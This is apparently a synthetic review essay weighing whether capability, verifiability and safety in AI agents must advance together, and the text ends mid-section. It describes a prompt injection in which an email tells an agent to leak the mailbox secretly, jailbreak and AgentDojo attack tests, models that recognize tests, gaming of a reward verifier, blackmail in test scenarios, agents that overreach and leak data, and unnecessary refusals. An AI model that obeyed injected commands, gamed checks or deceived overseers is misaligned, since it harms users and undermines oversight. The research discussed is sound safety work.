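# Capability, verifiability and safety in autonomous AI agents: must they be pursued together?

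## What do capability, verifiability and safety mean for an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model that developers connect to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a bank's payment service. People judge such agents by how much they can do (capability), how well others can check them (verifiability) and how little harm they cause (safety). Some researchers and companies hold that the three must advance together. Others think the goals conflict, and that developers should put safety first or slow gains in capability. The argument is hard to settle, partly because people use the same words for different things.

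The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare how two companies describe agents. OpenAI refers to systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic refers to systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The first description stresses the outcome, and the second stresses control over the steps. In *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) require only that a system perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree, separate from how well a system performs a given task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats autonomy as a design decision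 that a developer can vary without changing the underlying model.

Suppose an agent can read a person's email, send messages and pay bills. When an electricity bill arrives, an agent following the loop described in *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) reads the message, retrieves what its memory holds about earlier bills, proposes a payment, runs the proposal through whatever checks its developers have installed, and carries it out. It then updates its memory with the outcome for the next step. Reading a message changes nothing, but a payment is hard to reverse, and Xu notes that well-designed agents account for this difference by adding checks or asking for human confirmation before riskier actions. The same model could run an agent that drafts payments for the user to approve or one that pays whatever falls due without asking.

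### The three goals

Capability is how well an agent completes the tasks it is given, regardless of side effects. For the email agent, a fair measure is the share of bills it pays correctly and on time. An agent is safer when it causes harm less often and less severely, whether through error, misdirected goals or manipulation by others. The email agent might pay the wrong supplier, empty the account to clear a debt the user was disputing, or act on an email from a thief.

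Separating helpfulness from safety takes some care. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks for tool-using agents, and found that its helpfulness score in effect measured whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut deleted every reference to safety from the helpfulness scoring instructions and kept a separate safety score. Under the revised scoring, an agent that refuses everything typically gets 3 out of 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that completes the task recklessly gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and one that gathers information before acting can get 3 for both. But refusal is not always safe. One task requires the agent to send a fire crew to a burning building, and Plaut thinks refusing could be among the least safe responses. Similarly, an email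 agent can cause harm by never paying the home insurance.

Verifiability is how reliably and easily someone other than the agent can confirm that its results, reasoning or future behaviour are as claimed. One of these can be easy to check even when another is nearly impossible to check.

The finished result is usually the easiest to check. If the agent reports that it has paid the electricity company, the user can confirm this on the bank statement. But a correct result can hide the fact that the agent did something harmful along the way. In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer describes a user who asks an agent to summarise an inbox. One of the messages tells the agent to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address and not to mention it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in the material an agent reads. The agent carries out the commands,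 and the user gets a summary with no sign of the leak.

So one may also want to verify the reasoning and actions that led to the result. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability, meaning that at least one course of action reaches the goal, from reliability, meaning that every action on the course taken was permissible. Checking each action separately may still miss harm, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence, so *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) treats security as a property of behaviour over time. Timing also matters because some actions can't be undone. Microsoft's *Introducing Interwhen*, which presents a tool for checking agents while they run, uses the example of an agent operating an inbox, where an email can't be unsent.

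Checking the steps an agent took requires a record of them. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a ledger of the agent's actions. They also see value in the reasoning that language models write out before acting, but warn that models do not always rely on it. The ledger deserves more trust than the written reasoning, because a bank can confirm that a payment took place, but no outside party holds a comparable record of why the model made it.

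It is hardest to verify how an agent will behave in cases nobody has yet seen, such as whether it will pay a forged invoice next month if the supplier on the letterhead is real. Good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model that is safe while it only writes text may become unsafe once it has tools. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that a safety check on a chat interface does not transfer to an agent built around it.

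### Evaluation and formal verification

One of the two broad ways to get evidence about what an agent will do is evaluation, which means testing it on sample tasks to estimate its abilities or behaviour. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example, with 97 tasks and 629 security tests in simulated workplaces, travel agencies and banks. In the banking setting, one user task is to pay a bill, and one attacker goal is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. After each run, a short program inspects the state of the simulated environment and separately scores whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

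Such a test gives evidence about the cases in it and others like them. Meijer compares it to software testing, which can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for language models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a model may pass a test partly because it recognizes it as one.

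Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property in every case covered by a mathematical description of that system. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees by how much they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that someone tested, a distributional one covers inputs drawn from an assumed range, and a universal one covers every possible value. The paper reaches the universal level by leaving the language model out of the proof. Its method treats the AI as a black box that may request any action, and proves that the ordinary software between the AI and the outside world lets through only what a written policy allows. For the email agent, the policy might be that no payment over £200 goes to a payee who isn't on the user's list, and the proof would hold however clever or hostile the AI was.

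It would also leave out a good deal. Moon and Varshney assume that every effect on the world passes through the software they have verified, so the guarantee doesn't cover a bug in the operating system. Nor does it cover anything that depends on the meaning of words, such as whether a message the agent sends is true. A proof is also useful only if it proves the right property. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the agent plans to delete every text file on the disk. The plan provably meets the requirement that the two files be gone. The proof fails only if the requirement also includes leaving all other files unchanged. Similarly, a plan that pays the electricity bill and gives the rest of the account to a stranger meets the requirement "The electricity company has its £84".

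### How two goals can be related

Progress on one goal can bring progress on another. For example, an agent that reads invoices more accurately pays more bills correctly and spots more forgeries. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, found that models that follow instructions better were generally safer on long tasks. The trend was far from a guarantee, though, and the measure left out runs that failed to execute.

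The goals may instead be independent. Formatting a payment request correctly has little to do with resisting a fraudulent email. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, judges capability and safety gains to be only partly correlated, for a similar reason.

They may also conflict, as when the user insists on approving every payment and some bills go unpaid while the user is on holiday. Plaut trained four language models for safety, for helpfulness and for both at once, in various orders, and found that gains on one score tended to come with losses on the other, along a fairly straight line (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Yet across the runs that supplied the training data, the same two scores had almost no correlation (R² = 0.01). The models were small and Plaut used only one training method, so the linear relationship may not generalise. Still, the results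 show that whether two goals conflict depends on what is varied, since safety and helpfulness conflicted strongly across training recipes but not across individual runs.

### The Pareto frontier

Economists say that one design dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no available design dominates. A design on the frontier cannot be improved on one goal without a loss on another. The figures in the following table are invented.

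| Design of the email agent | Bills paid correctly (capability) | Actions an outsider can check (verifiability) | Weeks without harm (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo: acts alone, keeps few records | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| Approval: asks before each payment | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Draft: the user sends and pays | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Filter: acts alone, skips mail containing suspect words | 80% | 70% | 90% |

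Solo, Approval and Draft are on the frontier. Filter is not, because Approval beats it in every column. A developer who replaces Solo with Approval moves along the frontier, giving up ten points of capability for a large gain in the other two columns. Now suppose that someone invents a fifth design, in which software outside the language model enforces a list of payees and a spending limit and logs every action, and that it scores 95%, 92% and 97%. It dominates both Solo and Approval. The frontier itself has moved outward, and the old price of safety no longer applies. (Draft survives, since it is still the safest and the easiest to check.)

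*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) shows movement along the frontier between usefulness and safety. It describes a guardrail, a component that screens an agent's steps as it works, with an adjustable risk budget. Raising the budget lets through more harmless steps but also more dangerous ones, so usefulness rose and safety fell with all four language models tested. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports something closer to an outward push of the frontier, using guardrails that are fixed rules in ordinary software. With them, the share of unsafe runs by an agent built on GPT-5 fell from 20% to zero on one benchmark, while its task success rate rose from 0.68 to 0.70. With the older GPT-4o, unsafe runs fell from 52% to zero and success rose from 0.36 to 0.48. The method covers only requirements that someone can write down as rules, which excludes many of them.

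Much of the dispute over whether safety reduces capability fails to distinguish adjusting an existing design from changing it. Making an agent safer by adjusting its existing design will lose some capability, but changing the design may not, so people can disagree about the same agent and both be right. The alignment tax, meaning what a developer loses in capability, money or time by making a system safe, can therefore be positive or negative. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) rejects the common assumption of a downward-sloping frontier, where more safety means less capability, on the ground that safer agents are the ones companies will deploy. That may well be true, but it measures usefulness by what companies deploy, whereas most tests count completed tasks, so the paper's disagreement with the common view is partly a difference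 in what is being measured.

Improvement on every goal at once doesn't necessarily mean the frontier has moved outward, because the starting point may have been a poor design, like Filter in the table. *DreamGuard* (2026) compares eight set-ups of one agent, seven of them with a guardrail, on 48 dangerous and 52 harmless cases. Only two set-ups are on the frontier: the agent with no guardrail, which scored 18.75% for safety and 94.23% for usefulness, and the agent with the DreamGuard guardrail, which scored 72.92% and 90.38%. DreamGuard does at least as well as each of the other six on both scores. Compared with no guardrail, it completes about two fewer of the 52 harmless tasks. However, the comparison doesn't measure verifiability, and a guardrail that does worse on both of these scores might still be on a three-way frontier if it is easier to audit.

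### Three readings of "together"

The statement that the three goals must be pursued together can mean at least three things.

Technical dependence is the claim that developers cannot make progress on one goal without progress on the others. Moon and Varshney's work lends some support to a link in one direction, since more capable models made the agent's software easier to verify. Writing proofs about software by hand has long been too laborious for most projects. They had language models generate the specification and the proof, and a separate program checked the result.

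Matched pace is the view that people ought not to let any of the goals run ahead of the others. It is common in policy writing. Gabriel and colleagues write that our capacity to understand, explain and verify agents' behaviour "must keep pace with improvements in their capabilities". OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses nearly the same phrase about trustworthy systems, and Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want investment that lets safety research keep up with capability. The AI-45° Law, which proposes that capability and safety should rise in balance, is another example. The phrase "keep pace" doesn't specify what should happen if safety falls behind anyway, so some readers will take it as a call to spend more on safety and others as a reason to hold capability back.

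Joint measurement is the claim that work on one goal should report its effect on the other two. Xu comes close to this claim in advising developers to report an agent's success rate along with its safety violations, the completeness of its records and the cost of running it.

Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose only a stronger language model can write the proof that the email agent respects its spending limit. Then verifiability depends on capability, but developing them at a matched pace would be a mistake, because capability has to advance before the proof can be written. Joint measurement would not help the people training the stronger model either, because their work does not affect the agent until someone else uses the model to write the proof.

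Suppose instead that the agent's bill-paying, records and resistance to fraud are technically independent, so separate teams can improve each one alone. A bank might still be right to refuse the agent access to real accounts until all three are good enough. If the bank tests the finished product itself, the teams don't each need to report on all three.

Finally, if the agent runs only on a simulated inbox with play money, the teams can still work separately, and no harm results if capability advances faster than verifiability and safety. But a change that helps the agent read invoices might also make it more likely to follow commands hidden in them, and a team that measured only the bills paid would not detect this.

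## Why do some researchers hold that the three must advance together?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute in China, has made the most developed case for joint progress. Its researchers proposed a guiding principle in 2024. In 2025 they published a model that they present as a demonstration of that principle, and then a theory of how safety could keep up with capability over the long run. Others have reached similar views from more practical concerns about which agents people will trust and use.

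### The AI-45° Law

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, argue that safety work comes too late and in pieces. Developers build a model, find out how it fails, and then add protections one at a time. A defence designed for image recognition is hard to adapt to speech. Red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to expose its weaknesses, finds only some of them, and guardrails often make a system less flexible. They call the resulting systems "crippled AI", meaning powerful but fragile.

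As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Ideally, development follows the 45° diagonal, so that both improve at the same rate. This law is a rule to follow, not a description of actual development, which they think has fallen far below the line. Developers may stray from the diagonal "within a defined range", but the paper gives no figure for it.

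Two boundaries lie below the diagonal, where capability is high relative to safety. The red line marks catastrophic and irreversible outcomes. It covers autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with building weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. These five categories come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. The yellow line is an earlier warning. Models that cross it need stricter assurance than the basic testing that is enough before that point.

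Yang and colleagues treat verifiability as part of safety, so their graph has no separate axis for it. Their technical plan has three layers. In the first, developers train a model to approximate human values. In the second, people can trace and verify each step of the model's reasoning and intervene if necessary. In the third, the model reflects on its own decisions and considers what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Verifiability belongs mainly to the second layer. Suppose one agent becomes safer by refusing more requests and another by keeping better records. Both could move up the graph by the same amount, and the graph would not show that only the second had become easier to check.

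### Safety that evolves with capability

*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops the diagonal into a process it calls "safe-by-coevolution". The paper contrasts "Make AI Safe", which means fixing a system after building it, with "Make Safe AI", which means building safety in from the start. It argues that even built-in safety is inadequate if it relies on fixed guarantees, because new dangers appear after release. Safety measures should instead keep adapting, much as an immune system learns from exposure to disease. The paper acknowledges that this analogy is limited, because living systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas one catastrophic failure of an advanced AI system could be irreversible.

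In an email agent, their design would work roughly as follows. A fast model screens every message for known tricks, and a slower one reasons about the difficult cases. In a simulated environment, an attacking model keeps inventing forged invoices, and a verifier judges whether the defences held. Failures become training material, and forgeries found in real use help keep the attacker's inventions realistic. Safety in this design depends on verifiability as well as capability, because the verifier supplies the feedback, and the defences would be trained on wrong feedback if the attacker invented frauds that the verifier couldn't recognise.

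The long-run argument is a proof by induction. Let A(t) be the system at step t of its development, and let M be the set of systems that count as safe.

- Hypothesis 1: at some step t₀, developers have a system A(t₀) that is in M.
- Hypothesis 2: whenever A(t) is in M, there is an update that turns it into a system A(t+1) that is also in M.
- Conclusion: A(t) is in M at every step from t₀ onwards.

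The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the second hypothesis. As stated, that hypothesis is too easy to satisfy, because an update that changes nothing will keep a safe system safe. Sun and colleagues assume, but do not prove, the more important claim that there is always an update that makes the system more capable while keeping it safe.

They also expect systems to leave M sometimes. When one does, their "reset-and-recover" mechanism halts it, uses trusted earlier versions to work out what went wrong, and rebuilds a version that people can verify as safe. That would help with an email agent that had started approving odd invoices, but it would not recover money the agent had already sent to a thief.

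Sun and colleagues hold that safety can fall too far behind capability or get too far ahead of it. In their view, staying below the diagonal for long raises the risk of catastrophe, and rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

### Two promises from Safe Superintelligence

The American company Safe Superintelligence takes a different view of that last point. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 to build an AI system that is both safe and more capable than humans. The company says publicly that it approaches safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems, and that it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead".

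The promise to work in tandem is about how research is organised, while the promise to keep safety ahead is about its results. A company could have one team work on both capability and safety, and safety could still fall behind. It could also keep safety ahead without working in tandem, by having a separate safety team finish its work before anyone trains the next model. On the Shanghai graph, a company that kept safety ahead would always be above the diagonal, where Sun and colleagues see a risk of needless delay.

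The statement doesn't define "ahead", and outsiders have had little to examine. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), a Brazilian news report from July, put Safe Superintelligence's value at about $32 billion and noted that in two years it had released no product and given no public demonstration. The company says its business model protects its safety work from short-term commercial pressure, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some of its investors were believed to want progress towards a product. Its statement therefore shows what the company intends, but provides no evidence that the plan works.

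### The supporting arguments

One argument is that researchers can only test safety methods on systems capable enough to have the problem. Nobody could study how a hidden command in an email turns an agent against its user until agents could read email and act on it. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, says that traditional safety research dealt with individual model outputs and that safety frameworks haven't kept up with agents that use tools and long-term memory. The argument supports technical dependence in only one direction, since it shows that safety needs capability but not that capability needs safety. It is also hard to reconcile with matched pace, because if safety researchers have to wait for a capable system, capability will always be a step ahead. It is less clear how large that step must be, since a team can learn a lot about hidden commands from an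 ordinary agent with a simulated inbox.

Another argument is that nobody can responsibly give serious work to an agent they can't check. A company that can't tell whether an agent paid the right suppliers should not let it handle the accounts, however good it is at the job. This argument supports advancing capability, verifiability and safety at the same pace in deployed agents, but it doesn't show that a laboratory must hold back the agents it is still developing.

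Verifiability also matters during training, where its link to capability is more direct. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and is rewarded when it succeeds, so training needs a way to recognise success. Ammanabrolu, in *Societal Impacts and Agent Safety*, a lecture for a course on AI agents, describes how developers avoid this difficulty by calculating rewards only for tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics, code and games. To the extent that developers rely on this kind of training, capability depends on verifiability, which is a second direction of technical dependence.

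The two Shanghai papers both object to adding safeguards late, partly because it takes more work. If an agent writes and sends a payment in a single step, it can't stop to ask the user for approval, and its developers will have to restructure it to make that possible. This is a reason to design for all three goals from the start, and so to advance them together within each project. But some late additions work well, such as the fixed-rule guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. The argument is probably stronger for features that depend on how an agent works internally, such as traceable reasoning, than for limits that ordinary software can impose from outside.

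The final argument concerns adoption, and Ammanabrolu sums it up as "Not Safety vs Capability, Safety AND Capability". No one will use a safety method that sacrifices a lot of capability, and developers are also unlikely to adopt a very risky method of improving capability. This is mainly a case for measuring safety and capability together, because a developer can't tell whether a safety method sacrifices too much capability unless its inventors report the loss.

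The claim about risky methods is weaker than the claim about costly ones. In the same lecture, Ammanabrolu concedes that most of the safety methods he covers sacrifice some capability, and that economic incentives usually push towards more autonomy and lower costs. He therefore considers government policy and human design choices critical, which suggests that the market does not reject dangerous agents as reliably as it rejects weak ones.

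### SafeWork-R1: an attempt at joint improvement

Shanghai AI Laboratory's main evidence that the goals can advance together is *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a model of the same name. The model answers questions about text and images after reasoning in writing. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing model, and trained it further in four stages:

1. The model learned to reason at length by imitating worked examples, many of them from stronger models.
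2. Reinforcement learning raised its general ability, and then trained safety, moral judgement and general ability together.
3. More reinforcement learning rewarded shorter reasoning. The developers note that when a model of this kind receives a harmful request, its written reasoning is less often safe than its final answer.
4. The model learned to search the web for information and to say how confident it was in its answers.

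Much of the reward came from three other models, which the developers call verifiers. The safety verifier judges whether an answer is safe, and its training data had a separate label for unnecessary refusals. The value verifier learned from more than 80,000 examples to tell morally good answers from bad ones. The knowledge verifier gives lower scores to correct answers that look like lucky guesses. This training therefore used verifiability to improve capability and safety.

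The following table compares the trained model with the one its developers started from. All scores are percentages, and higher is better except in the last row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench: harmful requests that combine text and images | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench: requests whose safety depends on the situation pictured | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO: harmless-looking inputs that could lead to an unsafe answer | 38.2 | 90.5 |
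| XSTest-Safe: harmless requests that an overcautious model refuses | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| **Average of these four safety tests** | **63.4** | **89.2** |
| **Average of five tests of knowledge and reasoning** | **61.2** | **68.9** |
| IF-Eval: following instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Wrong answers given with confidence, when using web search | 43 | 8 |

Both averages rose, and the model didn't become safer by refusing harmless requests. The last row also shows a gain in verifiability, since users can more easily decide which answers to check if the model is rarely both confident and wrong.

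The developers applied versions of the same training to three other models. Safety improved greatly in all three, but capability results were more mixed. InternVL3-78B gained less than half a point on two of its five general tests. A version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.4 points on one mathematics test and gained 7.1 on another.

*SafeWork-R1* understates a loss in instruction following. The failure rate on IF-Eval, which tests this ability, rose from 13.7% to 25.1%, yet the paper concludes that there was "no significant drop". Its average for general ability leaves out IF-Eval, and half of the gain in that average comes from a single test of olympiad problems. Including IF-Eval would still leave an average gain, but would reduce it from 7.7 points to about 4.5.

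The developers' tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, also have a problem. In conversations of several turns, the share of harmless responses rose from 60.6% to 90.2%. But the responses were scored by the laboratory's own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. The model may therefore have learned to score well with the verifier as well as to be safe. When the developers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier hadn't scored as very harmful.

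It is also unclear how much the safety training contributed to the gain in general ability. The model received extra general training, which could explain the whole gain. A fairer test would compare it with a copy that received the same general training but no safety training. If the copy did better on the general tests, the safety training would have limited the gain in general ability, even though both scores rose. The original model may have been below the Pareto frontier, with room to improve on both goals.

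The developers raised general ability first because they had observed that models tend to lose their safety training when they later learn more complex tasks. They also thought that a more capable model would understand instructions better and so give fewer unsafe answers. On the graph, this plan moves right before it moves diagonally. It supports the claim that safety depends on capability, but the two don't advance at the same pace from the start. Sun and colleagues would allow this, since they tolerate temporary departures from the diagonal.

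### From a reasoning model to an agent

Most of these tests measure what the model says, and good behaviour in a chat may not carry over to an agent with tools. The last stage of training, in which the model chooses whether to think, search or read, is the closest to an agent's work. But the search tests measure accuracy and confidence, not whether a web page could trick the model into doing something harmful. The fall in the IF-Eval score is also more worrying for an agent, because *LPS-Bench* found a link between following instructions and safety.

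Evidence from agents that modify themselves is less encouraging. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined in these agents whether they updated their own models, memory, tools or procedures. One agent that operates a computer completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. In other experiments, agents that had experience only with harmless tasks became easier to attack on later, riskier ones. For example, an email agent might become less safe just by remembering hundreds of genuine invoices it had correctly paid.

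These results bear directly on the second hypothesis in the induction argument, that a safe system always has a safe next step. The survey treats it as an open question whether an agent can stay safe through repeated updates when no human influences its goals, feedback, updates or actions. Sun and colleagues keep people involved through user reports and human criticism, so their proposal could succeed even if agents can't stay safe without human influence. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, cites their idea in its discussion of self-modifying agents but cites no agent that has stayed safe this way.

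### The problem of a common scale

Another problem with the diagonal, which better experiments would not solve, is that capability and safety have no common unit. There is therefore no fact about whether they are improving at the same rate.

Suppose that an upgrade to the email agent raises the share of bills it pays correctly from 60% to 80%. The share of weeks in which it causes harm falls from 10% to 5%. Here are three ways to plot the same upgrade:

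| Units | Capability gain | Safety gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points for both | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Number of times the failure rate has halved, for both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentage points for capability; average days from one harmful week to the next for safety | 20 | 70 | 3.5 |

In the first row, safety is falling behind. In the second, the upgrade follows the diagonal because the share of unpaid or wrongly paid bills halved, from 40% to 20%, and so did the number of harmful weeks. In the third, a harmful week comes every 140 days instead of every 70, and safety seems to be advancing much faster than capability. More generally, multiplying the safety scale by k multiplies the slope by k, so any upgrade that improves both goals will have a slope of 1 if k is the capability gain divided by the safety gain.

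The problem affects the laboratory's own evidence. Sun and colleagues support their claim that safety is lagging with a chart on which leading models score higher for capability than for safety. But the size of that gap depends on how hard each test's questions are. In *SafeWork-R1*, the original model averaged 61.2 for capability and 63.4 for safety, which already put it slightly above the diagonal. The trained model averaged 68.9 and 89.2. Its safety score rose more than three times as much as its capability score, moving it further from the diagonal. Yet the report concludes that the model now "aligns more closely" with the AI-45° Law. Taken literally, the Law would imply that the model had become too safe for its abilities, which can't be what the laboratory means.

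One could measure both goals in money by comparing the value of an agent's work with the cost of the harm it causes. That would require a price for every kind of harm and would turn the Law into an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A defender might reasonably reply that the diagonal is only a picture of balance, but then a developer couldn't use it to determine whether a particular model is balanced.

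Part of the idea holds in any units. If both goals have improved, they have improved on any scale that keeps the same order from worse to better. A required level of safety for each level of capability also still applies. A bank might let an agent draft payments if it causes harm in at most one week in 20, send up to £200 if the rate is at most one week in 100, and send any amount only if the rate is at most one week in 5,000. Restating these limits in days or percentages would change the shape of the graph, but the same agents would pass.

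The yellow line in the original paper is close to this, since it marks the point where a model's capabilities approach a dangerous level. Sun and colleagues instead define it as the point where capability begins to outpace safety, which again requires measuring both on a common scale.

The laboratory's practical work relies on thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a framework that the laboratory published with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, in July 2025. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developers should add protections and oversight before they continue. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The framework is therefore more specific than "keep pace" about what should happen when safety falls behind. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological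 agents, for which the framework lists specific tests of biological knowledge. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory used the framework to assess the leading models of the time in seven areas of risk. No model had crossed a red line. Some had crossed yellow lines, though not for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

Thresholds are hard to apply because someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable at each level, and the safety tests have to measure something other than capability. Thresholds also drop the requirement that the three advance at the same rate. The bank's agent could become far better at reading invoices without becoming any safer, as long as it only drafted payments. To go from sending £200 to sending any amount, it would have to become 50 times safer, even if it was no better at paying bills.

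## Do agents become safer as they become more capable?

If agents became safer as they became more capable, the bank in the last example would only have to wait for a better model. Researchers have tested this idea mainly by ranking models by capability and by some measure of safety, then checking whether the rankings match. The result depends heavily on which kind of safety they measure.

### Safetywashing

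Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress, which is easy to do when a safety test mostly measures capability.

They took 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. If B(i, j) is model i's rescaled score on test j, and w(j) is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

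capability(i) = w(1)·B(i, 1) + w(2)·B(i, 2) + … + w(12)·B(i, 12)

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Finally, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 100% when the two rankings are identical, −100% when one is the reverse of the other, and near zero when they are unrelated. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

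| What a higher score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows more about everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Repeats fewer common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups more equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Commits fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −53.0% |
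| Repeats the user's own opinion less often | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Knows less that would help to make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests in the study closely tracked capability. The table suggests that what models know differs from how they tend to behave. More capable models knew more about ethics, yet they committed more violations in the games and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues mention this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement, because plausible arguments had predicted the correlations poorly.

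The choice of measure can also change the answer. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, which is p(1 − p) for a model that is right with probability p. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore gets a penalty of 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time, and about 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time.

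A safety test can have a low correlation with capability and still be useless. For example, scoring models by tossing a coin would give a correlation near zero but measure nothing. Avoiding medical myths makes a model safer for people to use, and this matters even if it correlates highly with capability. But if every new model improves on this anyway, safety researchers may do more good working on other problems.

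The main objection to the study came from a commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about it. The commenter pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have put more safety work into them. The correlations would then reflect the history of the industry rather than a natural link between capability and safety. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal, depend on which models one compares, and may not hold for later models. The researcher still considered them a useful starting point for deciding which problems will persist.

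### From chat models to agents

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of its tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were dangerous. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were usually more accurate judges (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings). This fits the earlier pattern, since recognising danger depends partly on knowledge. But for the narrower skill of recognising harmless records as harmless, the correlation fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20, so the strong link with capability in the smaller sample did not hold in the larger one.

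Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. Models of similar ability differed widely in safety on this test. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large answered 46.7% and 44.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but scored 0.78 and 0.24 for safety. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models, 0.89. It may not have refused more often, though, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails also gets a high score. Some of the apparent safety of weak agents is probably incompetence, and would disappear if they improved.

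Wang and colleagues also placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in these scenarios (correlation −0.44) but better at ordinary retail customer service (0.60). The researchers ran each model only once per test and call all their analyses exploratory, so the opposite signs of the two correlations matter more than their exact sizes.

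*LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday assistant tasks, identifies a way that capability can add risk even without an attacker or temptation. In the failures, capable agents often did too much, combining information from several services or altering stored files, and so leaked private data or changed things by accident. An email agent might, for example, answer a supplier's question about one bill by attaching the user's whole payment history. The safety scores are weaker evidence. Kimi-K2.7-Code, the most capable model on the ordinary tasks, scored 51.3 out of 100 for safety, behind GLM-5.1 at 59.5, but there were only 12 safety cases, so the gap could easily be chance.

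### More accurate, but not much more reliable

The clearest evidence that some safety accompanies capability comes from work on accidents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that another team had found error-free. They ran each task five times, and also tried rewording the instructions, changing data formats and making tools fail.

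Their 12 measures fall under four headings:

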